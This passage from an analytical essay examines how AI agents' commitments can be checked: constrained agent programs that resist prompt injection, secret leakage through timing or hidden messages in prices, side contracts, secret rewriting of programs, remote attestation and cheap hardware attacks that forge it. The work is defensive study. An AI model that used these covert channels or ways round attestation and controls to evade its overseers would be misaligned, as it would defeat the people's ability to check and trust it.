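CaMeL is designed for cases where the user and the privileged model can be trusted and the threat is text from outsiders. A buyer dealing with the trading agent can't assume that the seller or the seller's network is trustworthy, so only some of CaMeL's guarantees still help the buyer.

A network that can act only through the program still can't add steps to it, whether an outsider has fooled the network or training has given it harmful aims. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested something close to this by forcing subagents in their system, ELBA, to follow an attacker's instructions instead of their own. All 735 attacks failed for each of four models with policies on, while up to 42% succeeded with policies off. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351.

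Running a program exactly as written protects less if a network writes the program. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a new program for each request, and the system would run a harmful one as written too. A commitment program avoids this problem if its owner publishes a fixed text. Otherwise, designers can restrict what any program is able to do.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which treats the agent's own model as a possible attacker. The model writes code in a language whose compiler rejects any program that could send secret data to an unauthorised place. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets appeared in the agent's output. Without this protection, one of the models revealed secrets in 8 of 11 cases where the user asked for them directly or under a pretext. Garby and colleagues similarly prove that, in their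 language, even a fully compromised model can't write a program that gets around the policies, as long as the program contains no `endorse` and the developers have labelled the data and placed the checks correctly.

The policies may protect the wrong party. CaMeL's policies protect the user, so when the user is a seller, a rule against sending the seller's money to strangers does not stop the seller from overcharging a buyer. The buyer needs published rules that protect its own interests, such as a limit on the total payment.

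No label can establish that a network's answer is true. In both successful attacks on Randori, the task was to pay whatever a file instructed, and an attacker had changed the file. The payment followed the user's request, so blocking it would also have blocked the same task with an unaltered file. If the agent's own network is the threat, any of its answers could mislead in this way, and the buyer's protection comes from limits on the losses a wrong answer can cause.

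The benchmark results are also weak evidence about such a network, because AgentDojo's attacks are text written by outsiders. A network that trained with the program may have had thousands of chances to learn the program's gaps.

Timing is another weakness, since Odersky and colleagues also exclude it from their guarantees. A network could convey a secret by taking longer to compute some prices than others. The program could prevent this by releasing every price exactly two seconds after the request, and returning "no deal" if the network hasn't finished by then. But the network could still convey information by finishing in time for some requests and not others.

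## Can the agent act outside its program or replace it later?

A commitment program binds only the actions that pass through it, and only while it stays in force. Even if its text prevents the network from choosing any harmful action, the agent's owner may have a second bank account that the program doesn't control, or may install a different program next week.

### Deals outside the program

Suppose two shops buy the same item from the trading agent to resell it. Both are listed buyers, and the program charges each 52. The program's text guarantees them equal prices as long as the network never learns who is asking. The program runs exactly as written, but the owner then sends the first shop a rebate of 10 from another account. That shop has really paid 42 and can resell the item at 50 for a profit of 8, while the second shop would lose 2 at that price.

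An outside deal can also raise the price. Suppose the program charges 60 for a machine worth 70 to the buyer, and another of the owner's agents then charges 20 for the code that switches it on. The buyer pays 80 in total. The previous section's remedy for hidden fees, a limit on the total payment, doesn't help here because the program can only limit payments it handles.

Language models can already negotiate deals of this kind. In one contract that Wyse and colleagues tested, two players agree in advance to share their final points, and software enforces the split. The contract is meant to encourage cooperation, but two agents could also use it to undo terms that one of them has promised to someone else.

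Players can also undermine a program by making further commitments. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies this problem for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out money on a shared public ledger. In one contract from the literature, a seller publishes a digital fingerprint of a file, and the seller and buyer each put down a deposit. The seller then sends a file, which the buyer accepts or rejects. If the buyer rejects it, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint, and whoever was dishonest loses their deposit. With a price of 50, a deposit of 10 and a file worth 70 to the buyer, the results are as follows.

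| | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Right file, buyer accepts | 50 | 20 |
| Right file, buyer rejects | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong file, buyer accepts | 50 | −50 |
| Wrong file, buyer rejects | −10 | 0 |

Honest trade is the equilibrium if the players can't make other commitments. But suppose the seller first deploys a side contract that sends the right file only if the buyer's own side contract commits the buyer to rejecting it. The buyer gets 10 by making that commitment and 0 by refusing, so the buyer makes it and loses the deposit. The seller gains nothing, so Landis and Schwartzbach have to assume that players prefer to hurt each other when they lose nothing by it. A small bribe from one of the buyer's competitors would also give the seller a reason to do this.

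In this simplified version, a deposit above 20 would stop the attack, because the buyer would rather lose the sale. In the full version, the attack works with a deposit of any size. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "side contract resilient" if its equilibrium stays the same when every player can deploy a side contract, in any order. They prove that a similar sales contract is resilient. That contract sends disputes to an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provokes a false dispute risks losing the dispute.

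An algorithm can check resilience efficiently for two players who see each other's moves. With more than two players, no efficient method exists in general unless P = NP. The definition of resilience covers only commitments by the players themselves, so a resilient contract could still fail if an outsider paid one of them to break it.

### Copies and earlier arrangements

An agent could let its counterpart inspect all its code and weights on the machine where they negotiate, and still keep an identical copy elsewhere without a commitment program. The copy might even stay switched off until a certain date. In the war model, country 1's device commits it never to attack country 2's weak point. That commitment gives country 2 little protection if a second military command, outside the device, also receives the inspectors' report.

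Leskelä raises a related problem for agents that rebuild themselves to be easier to read. Another party might be able to check the new agent thoroughly, but making sure the old one hadn't secretly changed something in the environment beforehand would take a lot of work. For example, a seller could sign a long contract with an unreliable courier, then adopt a program that honestly promises to ship every item through its usual courier.

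Simple automatic devices have the same weakness. Even if a device is easy to understand, an intelligent agent decides where to put it and what surrounds it, and may arrange these so that it can still defect. Leskelä also thinks it would be impossibly strict to demand that an agent hide nothing relevant when it commits, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter. A counterpart therefore needs a narrower requirement that someone can check.

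### Exclusive control

One such requirement is that only the program can move the resource at stake. Suppose the seller keeps 1,000 in an account for refunds, and the program pays refunds from it. If the owner also has the password, they can empty the account the day before a refund is due. The program will still attempt the refund, but the payment will fail.

Hauser (2026), in *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement*, proves a general version of this point. The paper asks whether a borrower can keep control of an asset while a program retains the power to seize it if a public condition is met. This arrangement has four requirements:

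- The owner keeps the key to the asset, and nobody else has to sign for its use.
- The asset can move only in ways that the program allows.
- The owner can't remove the restriction alone.
- Anyone can trigger enforcement once the condition is met.

If the owner's key can always authorise a transfer that weakens the restriction, the third requirement fails, so no program can meet all four requirements. Hauser shows that this is true of standard accounts on the Ethereum ledger and of two newer, programmable kinds of account in their usual form. Adding rules to the program doesn't help, because the transfer bypasses the program. Either the owner must hand over the asset, or the ledger must check every transfer against the restriction.

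There can be many ways around an agent's program. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an attempt to prove that only an AI agent could use its account on the social network X. The developers ran the agent's software in sealed hardware, which generated new passwords for the account and the linked email address. They also chose an email account with no recovery option, removed any phone number, disconnected other apps and logged out every existing session. If they had missed one of these steps, they might have been able to post as the agent. Even with these precautions, an outside company ran the language model that wrote the posts, and the developers had to trust that company to run the model faithfully.

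Exclusive control of one account also doesn't show that the agent has no other account. Exclusive control can still support a promise to pay, since the money is there and nobody else can take it, or a promise to deliver something unique. If only the program can transfer ownership of a house, a hidden copy of the agent can't sell the same house to someone else.

Promises never to do something are harder to support, because the agent might break them using undisclosed resources. The second shop would need to know that no account anywhere had paid its rival a rebate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that an AI system could become more trustworthy by committing to erase private information it receives. But a counterpart would also need evidence that the system hadn't already copied the information elsewhere.

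Sometimes the counterpart can change the deal so that the outside action no longer benefits the agent. The buyer of the machine could place the 60 in escrow, an account that releases the money only once the machine runs. The seller then can't demand another 20 for the code without risking the sale. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts among the commitment devices that AI agents could use. The second shop has no such solution and can only allow for the possibility that its rival pays less.

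### Rewriting a contract after others have relied on it

A program's control of a resource, even if complete, lasts only as long as the program stays in place. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes how a delegate can serve as a commitment device when its instructions are irreversible. The earlier example of two competing firms relied on the instructions being irreversible. The public bonus for firm 1's manager led firm 2 to cut its output to 8 units, and firm 1 earned 112.

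But once firm 2 has settled on 8 units, firm 1's most profitable output is (30 − 8)/2 = 11 units, which would earn it 121. The owner and manager can secretly cancel the bonus and share the extra 9. If firm 2 foresees this, it ignores the announcement, and each firm produces 10 units and earns 100, just as it would with no bonus.

The same problem affects threats. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that tries to keep out a competitor by signing a contract with its workers that keeps production so high that entering the market would be unprofitable. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers would both gain from agreeing to produce less. The competitor knows this, so the contract doesn't deter it.

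Dewatripont finds that the contract can still work if the firm or the workers have private information. Any new agreement must then give the informed side a reason to report truthfully, and an agreement to cut production might not.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) shows how ignorance can protect a commitment. In a version of one of its examples, a buyer makes a seller a low or a high offer. The seller gains 1 from accepting the low offer, 3 from accepting the high one and nothing from refusing. She wants to commit to refusing the low offer, so she signs a contract with a third party, who will pay her 1.5 if she refuses. She now does better by refusing the low offer, which gets her 1.5 instead of 1, but she still accepts the high one. A buyer who expects this makes the high offer, so the third party never has to pay.

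Suppose the buyer makes the low offer anyway. If the third party can see this, he can pay the seller 1 to cancel the contract. She then accepts the low offer and gets 2 in total, and he loses 1 instead of 1.5. The buyer can therefore safely make the low offer. But if the third party can't see the offer, the seller could ask for the same payment after a high offer, which she would have accepted without being paid. As long as he suspects this, he refuses to pay, and the contract stays in force. Gerratana and Koçkesen also give a coordination game in which the third party's ignorance isn't enough to preserve the commitment.

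Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study principals whose delegates have private information. The principals announce their delegates' contracts publicly but can always rewrite them in secret. The announcements can still have some effect. Whether they do depends partly on whether more activity by one delegate makes the other want to do more or less, and partly on how each delegate's actions affect the other principal.

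Some commitment can survive even if one side can replace the contract on its own. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, study a seller of a durable good who can keep or replace a contract in each period. The Coase conjecture is that a patient seller who can't commit to future prices will earn little more than the lowest amount a buyer might be willing to pay, because buyers wait for the price to fall. They show that a seller with access to these contracts earns more than that, however patient the two sides are. Their result also depends on private information, since the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the good.

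Such frictions do less to keep a commitment program in place. The firm in Dewatripont's example needs its workers' agreement to change the contract, but the owner of a program may only need to upload a new file. If counterparts can't detect the change, the published program may give them no more assurance than a secret one. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that under some standard assumptions, contracts that outsiders can't observe add no commitment.

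Secret rewriting is different from the renegotiation programs used in safe Pareto improvements, whose published text already states when they will accept a change.

### Making a program harder to replace

The simplest protection is a lock that prevents anyone from changing the program. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) distinguishes strong smart contracts from weak ones by how hard they are to revoke or modify. *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts* argues that smart contracts can commit people to specific trades more firmly than ordinary contracts and courts can.

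A less drastic option is for the trading agent's owner to announce every change in advance and keep the old program running until the notice period ends. If delivery can take 30 days and the buyer then has 14 days to return the item, the notice period must be at least 44 days to cover every trade made before the announcement. In the experiment on X, the hardware released the account's passwords to a human administrator after seven days, so the agent couldn't have made a reliable promise about the tenth day.

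Alternatively, each trade could stay under the version of the program in force when it began. The owner could then change the terms for new customers immediately, but the old version would have to keep control of any money it may have to pay out.

Deposits make replacement expensive but not impossible. *CrudiTEE* (2024), a design for cryptocurrency wallets, requires the company that runs the wallet to put down collateral. The company loses it if someone uses a customer's key without permission or if the company refuses a legitimate request. This works only if the customer can prove the violation publicly. The deposit must also exceed what the owner could gain. In the example of the two firms, a deposit of 5 wouldn't stop the owner and manager from cancelling the bonus, because they would share a gain of 9. The owner must also be unable to withdraw the deposit, which again requires exclusive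 control.

Another option is to allow changes only with the counterpart's consent. This protects promises, because a buyer who is owed a refund won't agree to cancel it without compensation. It makes threats much less binding, because the target would gladly agree to cancel, and the owner would too if carrying out the threat would also hurt them. The weaker protection for threats may be an advantage, since *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship.

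### When the program is wrong

Any protection against replacement also makes it harder to fix mistakes. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a fault in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and took cryptocurrency worth about $60 million. According to Landis and Schwartzbach, the contract's code didn't do what its designers intended. The contract was hard to change, but enough people agreed to change Ethereum's own code to reverse the loss, and the network split into Ethereum and Ethereum Classic.

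The automatic nuclear retaliation systems that Leskelä discusses are the extreme case. After an attack, retaliation may gain the victim nothing, so an enemy might doubt that a human would order it. An automatic system removes that doubt, but if no one can cancel the retaliation, no one can stop it after a false alarm.

Leskelä points out that it is harder to set a suitable trigger when a player has worse models of the other players, which is a particular problem for agents that can't interpret each other. The system the Soviet Union presumably built also received little publicity, so it risked a mistaken launch while doing less to deter an attack.

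A commercial program can allow some corrections without letting its owner change it at will. For example, the trading agent's owner could be allowed to lower the maximum price immediately but have to wait 44 days to raise it. The owner could also be allowed to stop accepting new trades at any time, as long as the program completed or refunded the existing ones.

Cancelling existing trades is harder to handle. Suppose the owner may cancel by refunding the buyer and paying a fee of 5. If the item sold for 60 and another customer now offers 68, the owner can cancel, resell for 8 more and pay only 5. A fee of 15 would prevent this, but it would also deter the owner from cancelling a trade that loses 12 because of a fault in the program. The program could waive the fee for genuine faults only if it could recognise them in a way the owner couldn't manipulate.

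## How can a counterpart check which program is running?

Program games assume that the code a player shows is the code that plays for it. In practice, a seller can send a buyer the ten-line trading program and run something else on its server. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose Row sends Column the exact-copy program but runs one that always defects. Column's program compares the texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. A more sophisticated program that simulates Row's text or searches for proofs about it has the same weakness, because it also examines only the file it received.

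DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle to using their programs, since an agent would have to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. Work on program games has mostly left open how an agent could do that.

A digital signature can show which program is running only if it comes from something that records which program the machine loads and that the seller doesn't control. The main candidate is the processor. If the seller signs the program with a secret key, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but it shows only that the file came from the seller, who can sign one program and run another.

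### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a machine produces evidence about its own software that a distant party can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines a common vocabulary for it. The "attester" is the machine being examined, the "verifier" checks the evidence, and the "relying party" decides whether to deal with the machine. In the trading example, the seller's server is the attester and the buyer is the relying party. The buyer can also act as verifier or leave that job to a service it trusts.

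A typical check has four steps:

1. When the server loads the program, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, known as a hash or measurement. Changing a single space gives a different fingerprint, and it should be infeasible to find two files with the same one.
2. The buyer sends the server a long random number as a challenge.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the challenge together, using a key that the server's owner can't extract.
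4. The buyer checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the fingerprint matches a published reference value.

Without the challenge, the seller could save a signed statement from a day when the server ran the right program and keep sending it.

Software that measured itself could give a false result, so each layer measures the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program then measures the operating system's core. A further step would measure the application. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the buyer has to rely on the manufacturer to vouch for it.

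On cloud servers, this check usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the machine whose memory is encrypted to keep out even the machine's operator. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

A commitment program can perform the check itself. The first line of the trading program, which looked for the counterpart's text in a list, would become something like this:

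```
challenge = random_number()
statement = counterpart.attest(challenge)
if (signed_by_genuine_chip(statement)
        and statement.challenge == challenge
        and statement.fingerprint in ACCEPTED):
    offer a price as before
else:
    return "no deal"
```

If two agents check each other, the hardware has to measure each program separately from its list, for the same reason that the original trading program kept its list in another file. Each list then contains only program fingerprints, and the signed statement includes a second fingerprint for the list, so the counterpart can check which programs are on it.

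Attestation can also control disclosure. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a trained model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass the check. This is a simple form of the conditional disclosure discussed earlier. The evidence can be sensitive too, because it reveals what software a machine runs, which can help an attacker. If each side wants to see the other's evidence first, one of them must have evidence that is safe to show a stranger. An agent whose commitment program is already public risks less by showing its evidence first, although that evidence may still reveal an outdated operating system.

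### Linking the fingerprint to a readable text

The fingerprint is usually computed from compiled code, which is hard to read, so the buyer needs to know that this code came from the published source. Compilers often insert dates, folder names and other incidental details, so two people who compile the same source can get different files. A reproducible build fixes the versions of the tools and removes those details. Anyone can then compile the source, compute the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the signed statement.

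This comparison is as strict as the exact-copy test, but the strictness does less harm here. The buyer can judge the source by reading it, proving something about it or simulating it, and needs the fingerprint only to connect that source to the machine. A reformatted program needs only another entry on the list.

The seller might still show one buyer a version with a hidden fault and everyone else a sound one. A public log makes this harder to hide. Sellers add the fingerprint of every build to a record that allows additions but no deletions, and buyers reject builds that aren't in it. The log arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so a buyer needs only about 20 of them to confirm that a particular build is in a log of a million entries. The log doesn't stop a seller from publishing a bad build, but it lets everyone else see it too.

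A neural network's weights are also a file, and a computer can fingerprint them just as easily. The fingerprint can show that this is the network an auditor tested, which makes the auditor's results more useful. But the buyer can't read the weights, and rebuilding them from source would mean repeating the training. That could be very expensive and might still not produce identical weights, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

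The short program also needs firmware and an operating system, which are far longer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, which uses this hardware, Google publishes signed copies of the firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source code, so outsiders can inspect the file but can't match it to readable code. Microsoft has published the source of a similar layer in its Azure cloud, but customers can't confirm that the running copy matches it. A buyer who has read all ten lines of the trading program would still have to trust Google or Microsoft for the software beneath it.

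### What a valid statement leaves open

A valid statement shows that some machine loaded a particular program, but the buyer might be connected to a different machine. A dishonest server could forward the buyer's challenge to an honest one, pass back the signed statement, and then carry on the conversation itself.

The usual defence is to tie the statement to the encrypted connection, but this has proved difficult. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing so. None prevented an attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Sardar (2026) formally analyses such protocols, using AI agents as the example. An IETF working group is collecting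 requirements from companies that plan to use these protocols.

Even if the server runs the trading program faithfully, the seller may ignore its output and charge whatever it likes. The standard remedy is a private key that exists only inside the attested program. The program creates the key pair when it starts, and the hardware includes the public key in the signed statement. If the bank that holds the refund account accepts only orders signed with the private key, the seller can't issue an order that the program didn't make. The agent on the social network X described in the previous section used a similar method, with passwords generated inside sealed hardware.

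Signed offers also help when a connection is diverted, because a machine in the middle can't alter an offer without invalidating the signature. It could still read any secrets the buyer sends it.

The equipment can also check which program is running. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that power grids and other dangerous machinery accept commands only from attested software that meets the operator's policy. Similarly, a warehouse robot could ship goods only on the attested program's instructions. None of these checks rules out a second robot or an undisclosed copy of the agent with other resources.

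#### Settings, prompts and models

The measurement may also miss something that the program reads. If the trading program took its limits from a settings file outside the measurement, the seller could raise the maximum from 60 to 90 without changing the fingerprint. A language model's prompt raises the same problem, since changing it can completely change the model's behaviour. The remedy is to measure every file that affects the program, or at least to include each file's fingerprint in the statement.

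The tables that a cloud server's host passes to a virtual machine as it starts are easy to overlook. According to the Ritual developer's essay, they can contain code with access to the machine's private memory, and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. A host could therefore introduce harmful code even if the firmware were open and reproducible.

If the program calls a model run by another company, the statement covers the program but not the model. The owner could load the model in the same protected environment and include its weights in the measurement. Or the other company could attest its own machine and sign each answer with a key created there. A large model normally runs on a graphics processor, which needs its own statement, and the buyer has to know that the graphics processor and the main processor belong to the same system.

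A well-designed commitment program reduces the need for these checks. A listed buyer who relies only on the trading program's price limits doesn't need to know which network answered. Buyers need this information if they rely on test results for a particular network, or on a promise that every customer gets prices from the same one.

#### Changes after the check

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. A fresh signature can also cover an old measurement. For example, a server may sign today's challenge together with a fingerprint taken when it started three months ago, and an attacker may have taken over the running program since then.

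Buyers can ask for a new statement before each important trade, and designers can stop the program from loading more code after it starts. The hardware can also lock the program's key to its fingerprint, so that a replacement program can't use it. Birkholz and colleagues describe another option, a protected timer that restarts the machine unless it regularly receives fresh evidence of good health. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, also covers making a program's network identity depend on attestation.

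Short-lived keys limit the damage from an unnoticed change. Suppose the program's key expires every hour and the bank pays out at most 600 an hour from the refund account. Someone who takes over the program just after a check can steal at most 600 if the next check detects the takeover. Restarting the program before each check would make detection more likely, because an attack that exists only in memory would disappear and a changed file would produce a different fingerprint.

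### AI systems that already use attestation

Most current uses of attestation in AI protect the user's data from whoever runs the model. Examples include Meta's Private Processing and Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project that runs AI models on other people's Apple computers. According to the Ritual developer's essay, Darkbloom relies on Apple's device attestation and on the operating system to isolate the work, and lacks the encrypted memory of a server TEE.

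The same signed statement can help a user of such a system check who can read a conversation, and help the buyer in the trading example check what the seller's agent can do to the buyer. But it helps only if the measured program contains a commitment worth checking. An attested server running the `network_approves` program from an earlier section would prove only that it leaves every decision to an unreadable network.

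The agent on X came closer, since attestation supported a promise that only the agent could post to its account. But its language model ran elsewhere, so attestation of the agent's own software couldn't show which model wrote the posts.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of these checks depend on the chip keeping its signing key secret and measuring programs correctly. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on server hardware from Intel and AMD, each using an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed one of the attacks, Battering RAM, using an interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros.

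The other two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, extracted keys that let the attacker sign false statements. Both needed about $1,000 of equipment. According to the Ritual developer's essay, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. WireTap's developers used a forged statement to join the test version of Secret Network, a system for private computation, and received a secret meant only for its trusted machines. An agent that discloses private information to any counterpart with a valid statement could disclose it to an attacker in the same way.

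In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran a language model interface without hardware protection, yet it passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors. They had borrowed the Nvidia attestation from another computer, and no reliable evidence tied it to the machine that presented it.

The manufacturers don't intend to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the attack, repeats that its products' protections don't cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update can't correct the memory encryption in its current processors.

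This position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries about intruders. It is much less reassuring for the buyer in the trading example, because the seller has the most to gain from a false statement and, if the server is in its own office, has all the physical access it needs.

#### The position in 2026

Physical attacks on DDR5, the memory in today's cloud servers, have since become cheaper. TEE.fail needed about $1,000 of equipment, and Battering RAM's inexpensive device worked only on the older DDR4. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 of parts. It makes some memory updates disappear without the processor detecting the loss. Installing it takes one brief visit to the server, and the rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel TDX, a virtual machine with a hidden back door can then obtain a valid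 statement with the fingerprint of a legitimate program.

Other attacks need no device on the memory. *Mior* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, interferes with how AMD's protection starts up. The attacker must control the server's main software and firmware, which a seller who owns the machine already does. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team made a malicious virtual machine produce statements that described a harmless one. AMD lists a firmware fix from August and planned to send server makers a further update in December. Fabricked, a related attack from earlier in the year, could also forge statements without physical access, with a 100% success rate according to Tom's Hardware.

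Software flaws can be patched, and a buyer can refuse to deal with machines that lack the latest update. The main remedy for physical attacks is to establish where the machine is and who has access to it. The Ritual developer's essay treats this as a separate layer of evidence that chip makers' attestation doesn't supply. Anyone can run Google's published firmware on a suitable machine in a basement, and the signed statement will look just like one from Google's data centre.

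Several ways of adding the missing evidence exist or are in development:

- Amazon signs the statements for its Nitro system itself, so they identify the operator. The system has no memory encryption, and the buyer has to trust Amazon completely.
- Intel has specified an endorsement in which a data centre confirms that it controls a particular processor. The tools weren't available when the essay appeared.
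- *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to verify which provider's platform a virtual machine runs on, with a candidate design for Google Cloud.
- Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only individual processors known to be in secure places.

Every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission checks beyond attestation or added them. A buyer who follows their example has to trust a data-centre operator as well as a chip maker.

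#### Signatures

Someone who could break the signature method could forge an attestation without touching the machine. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it isn't publicly known whether the weaknesses affect attestation, including the ECDSA signatures on Intel's TDX statements.

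The post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, rest on different mathematics, so these weaknesses don't affect them. Some attestation hardware can adopt these standards. In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announced that its specification for security chips now supports attestation keys based on ML-DSA, one of the standards. Chips already in use may not support it, and a new signature doesn't protect a buyer if the key behind it is still certified by an older, weaker signature.

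It also matters when a signature method is broken. A break next year does not harm the buyer in a trade that ends within 44 days, but a commitment meant to last ten years needs a way to replace its keys without letting the owner replace the program.

### Proving that a program ran correctly

The buyer can also use cryptography to check the program without trusting a chip's report. The seller runs the program and produces a short proof that this program gives this output for the stated input. The buyer checks the proof without repeating the whole run.

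Many of these systems record the run as a table with one row for each step. The program's rules become equations that link neighbouring rows, and the prover expresses the table as polynomials. The prover must first commit to the table by publishing a fingerprint of it, so that the entries can't be changed later. The verifier then tests the equations at random points.

A few random tests are enough because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks one of p possible points at random, it misses a difference with probability at most

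d / p.

If d is one million and p is around 2¹²⁸, this is about 3 × 10⁻³³. A complete system also has to show that the prover's answers match the table it committed to, which adds a small chance of error.

Checking a proof can take very little work, but producing it takes far more work than running the program. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 100,000 times as much. If the readable part of the trading program takes 10,000 steps, the proof takes a billion, or about one second on a processor that does a billion steps per second. The same processor would need about 28 hours to prove a single run of a network with a billion multiplications, and a language model repeats such a run for every word or part of a word it writes. Specialised methods and faster hardware shorten these times, but proving the network's run still takes much longer than proving the readable part's.

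Some shortcuts exist because most of a network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C for tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the buyer could repeat about a billion multiplications, or it could pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only 3 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided that the arithmetic is exact and the numbers in r are drawn from a large enough range. But the buyer needs to see A and B, which include the network's weights. If the seller wants to keep the weights secret, it needs a proof that reveals nothing about them, which takes more computation.

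Proving only the wrapper and accepting whatever number the network supplied achieves almost nothing for the price limit. The proof would establish only that some number, after clipping, gives the offered price. That is true of every price from 40 to 60, and the buyer can see whether the price is in that range without a proof.

A proof of the wrapper is more useful when the rule depends on data that the buyer can't see. Suppose the seller commits to charging its cost plus 10, and an auditor has signed the cost figure without publishing it. The seller can then prove that the price follows from the signed figure and keep the rest of its accounts private. Anyone who knows this rule can work out the cost from the price, but a rule that only capped the margin would reveal less.

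Equal treatment is harder to prove. If the seller promises that all customers get prices from the same network, it can publish a fingerprint of the weights and prove that each price came from them. Each proof must cover the network's whole calculation. For a simple product, replacing the network with a published pricing formula would take far less computation.

A proof also concerns a run that has already happened. If the program uses random numbers, the seller could run it twenty times and prove only the run it likes best, unless the buyer helps choose the numbers. The seller could also ignore an unfavourable result and produce no proof. As with attestation, the resource at stake has to depend on the check, for example through an account that releases money only when it receives a valid proof.

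## Can a sealed environment, a third party or a public ledger run the program instead?

A buyer has good reason to doubt a signed statement from a server in the seller's office, because the seller can tamper with the hardware that signs it. The buyer and seller could instead run the program somewhere neither of them controls.

| Where the program runs | Whom both sides must trust | What stays private | What the arrangement can enforce |
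|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment | The maker and operator of the hardware | Everything except the agreed output | Release or deletion of information, and payments from money it controls |
| Third party | The third party | Whatever the third party keeps to itself | Only the moves that players hand over |
| Public ledger | The computers that maintain the ledger, and anyone who reports outside facts to it | Very little | Transfers of assets that the program holds |

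### A box that deletes its contents

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a sealed box as a way for agents to read each other's code without exposing their secrets. Suppose the seller's item cost 35 and the buyer would pay up to 50. The protocol would run like this:

1. Each agent places a copy of itself in the box. The copies can't act outside it.
2. The copies read all of each other's code, including the private figures and the rules that govern what each agent does and discloses.
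3. They work out what those rules produce, for example a price of 42 with neither private figure disclosed.
4. They report this result to the original agents.
5. If a copy tries to pass on something that the other agent's rules withhold, such as the cost of 35, the box deletes its contents.

The agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions, and the box only checks what leaves it. But the box has to recognise a forbidden message, and a copy could hide one in its report, much as a network can hide one in its prices. Even if the box released only an agreed price at a fixed time, the buyer's copy could trigger a deletion whenever the cost was below 40, and the buyer would learn something from the missing report.

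The box also cannot control the original agents. The seller could put in a copy that differs from the agent outside, or agree to a price of 42 and then charge 60.

Either side could add a hidden exit to a box it built, so an outsider would have to supply and run the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton also mention secure multi-party computation, in which the parties jointly calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. This requires no box, but it is slow for large neural networks.

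### Selling an invention without giving it away

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) also brings the payment into the arrangement, so that the arrangement can enforce a deal. The paper starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described: an inventor has to explain an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's backing, and the inventor could earn 40 from it without backing. In an ordinary negotiation, the investor could take the idea and pay nothing, so the inventor keeps it secret and earns 40. The investor gets nothing.

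In the proposed arrangement, an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into secure hardware, and the investor gives its agent a spending limit. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the investor receives the invention and the inventor receives the payment. If either declines, the hardware deletes the whole session, including everything the investor's agent has learned, which a human negotiator couldn't forget on demand.

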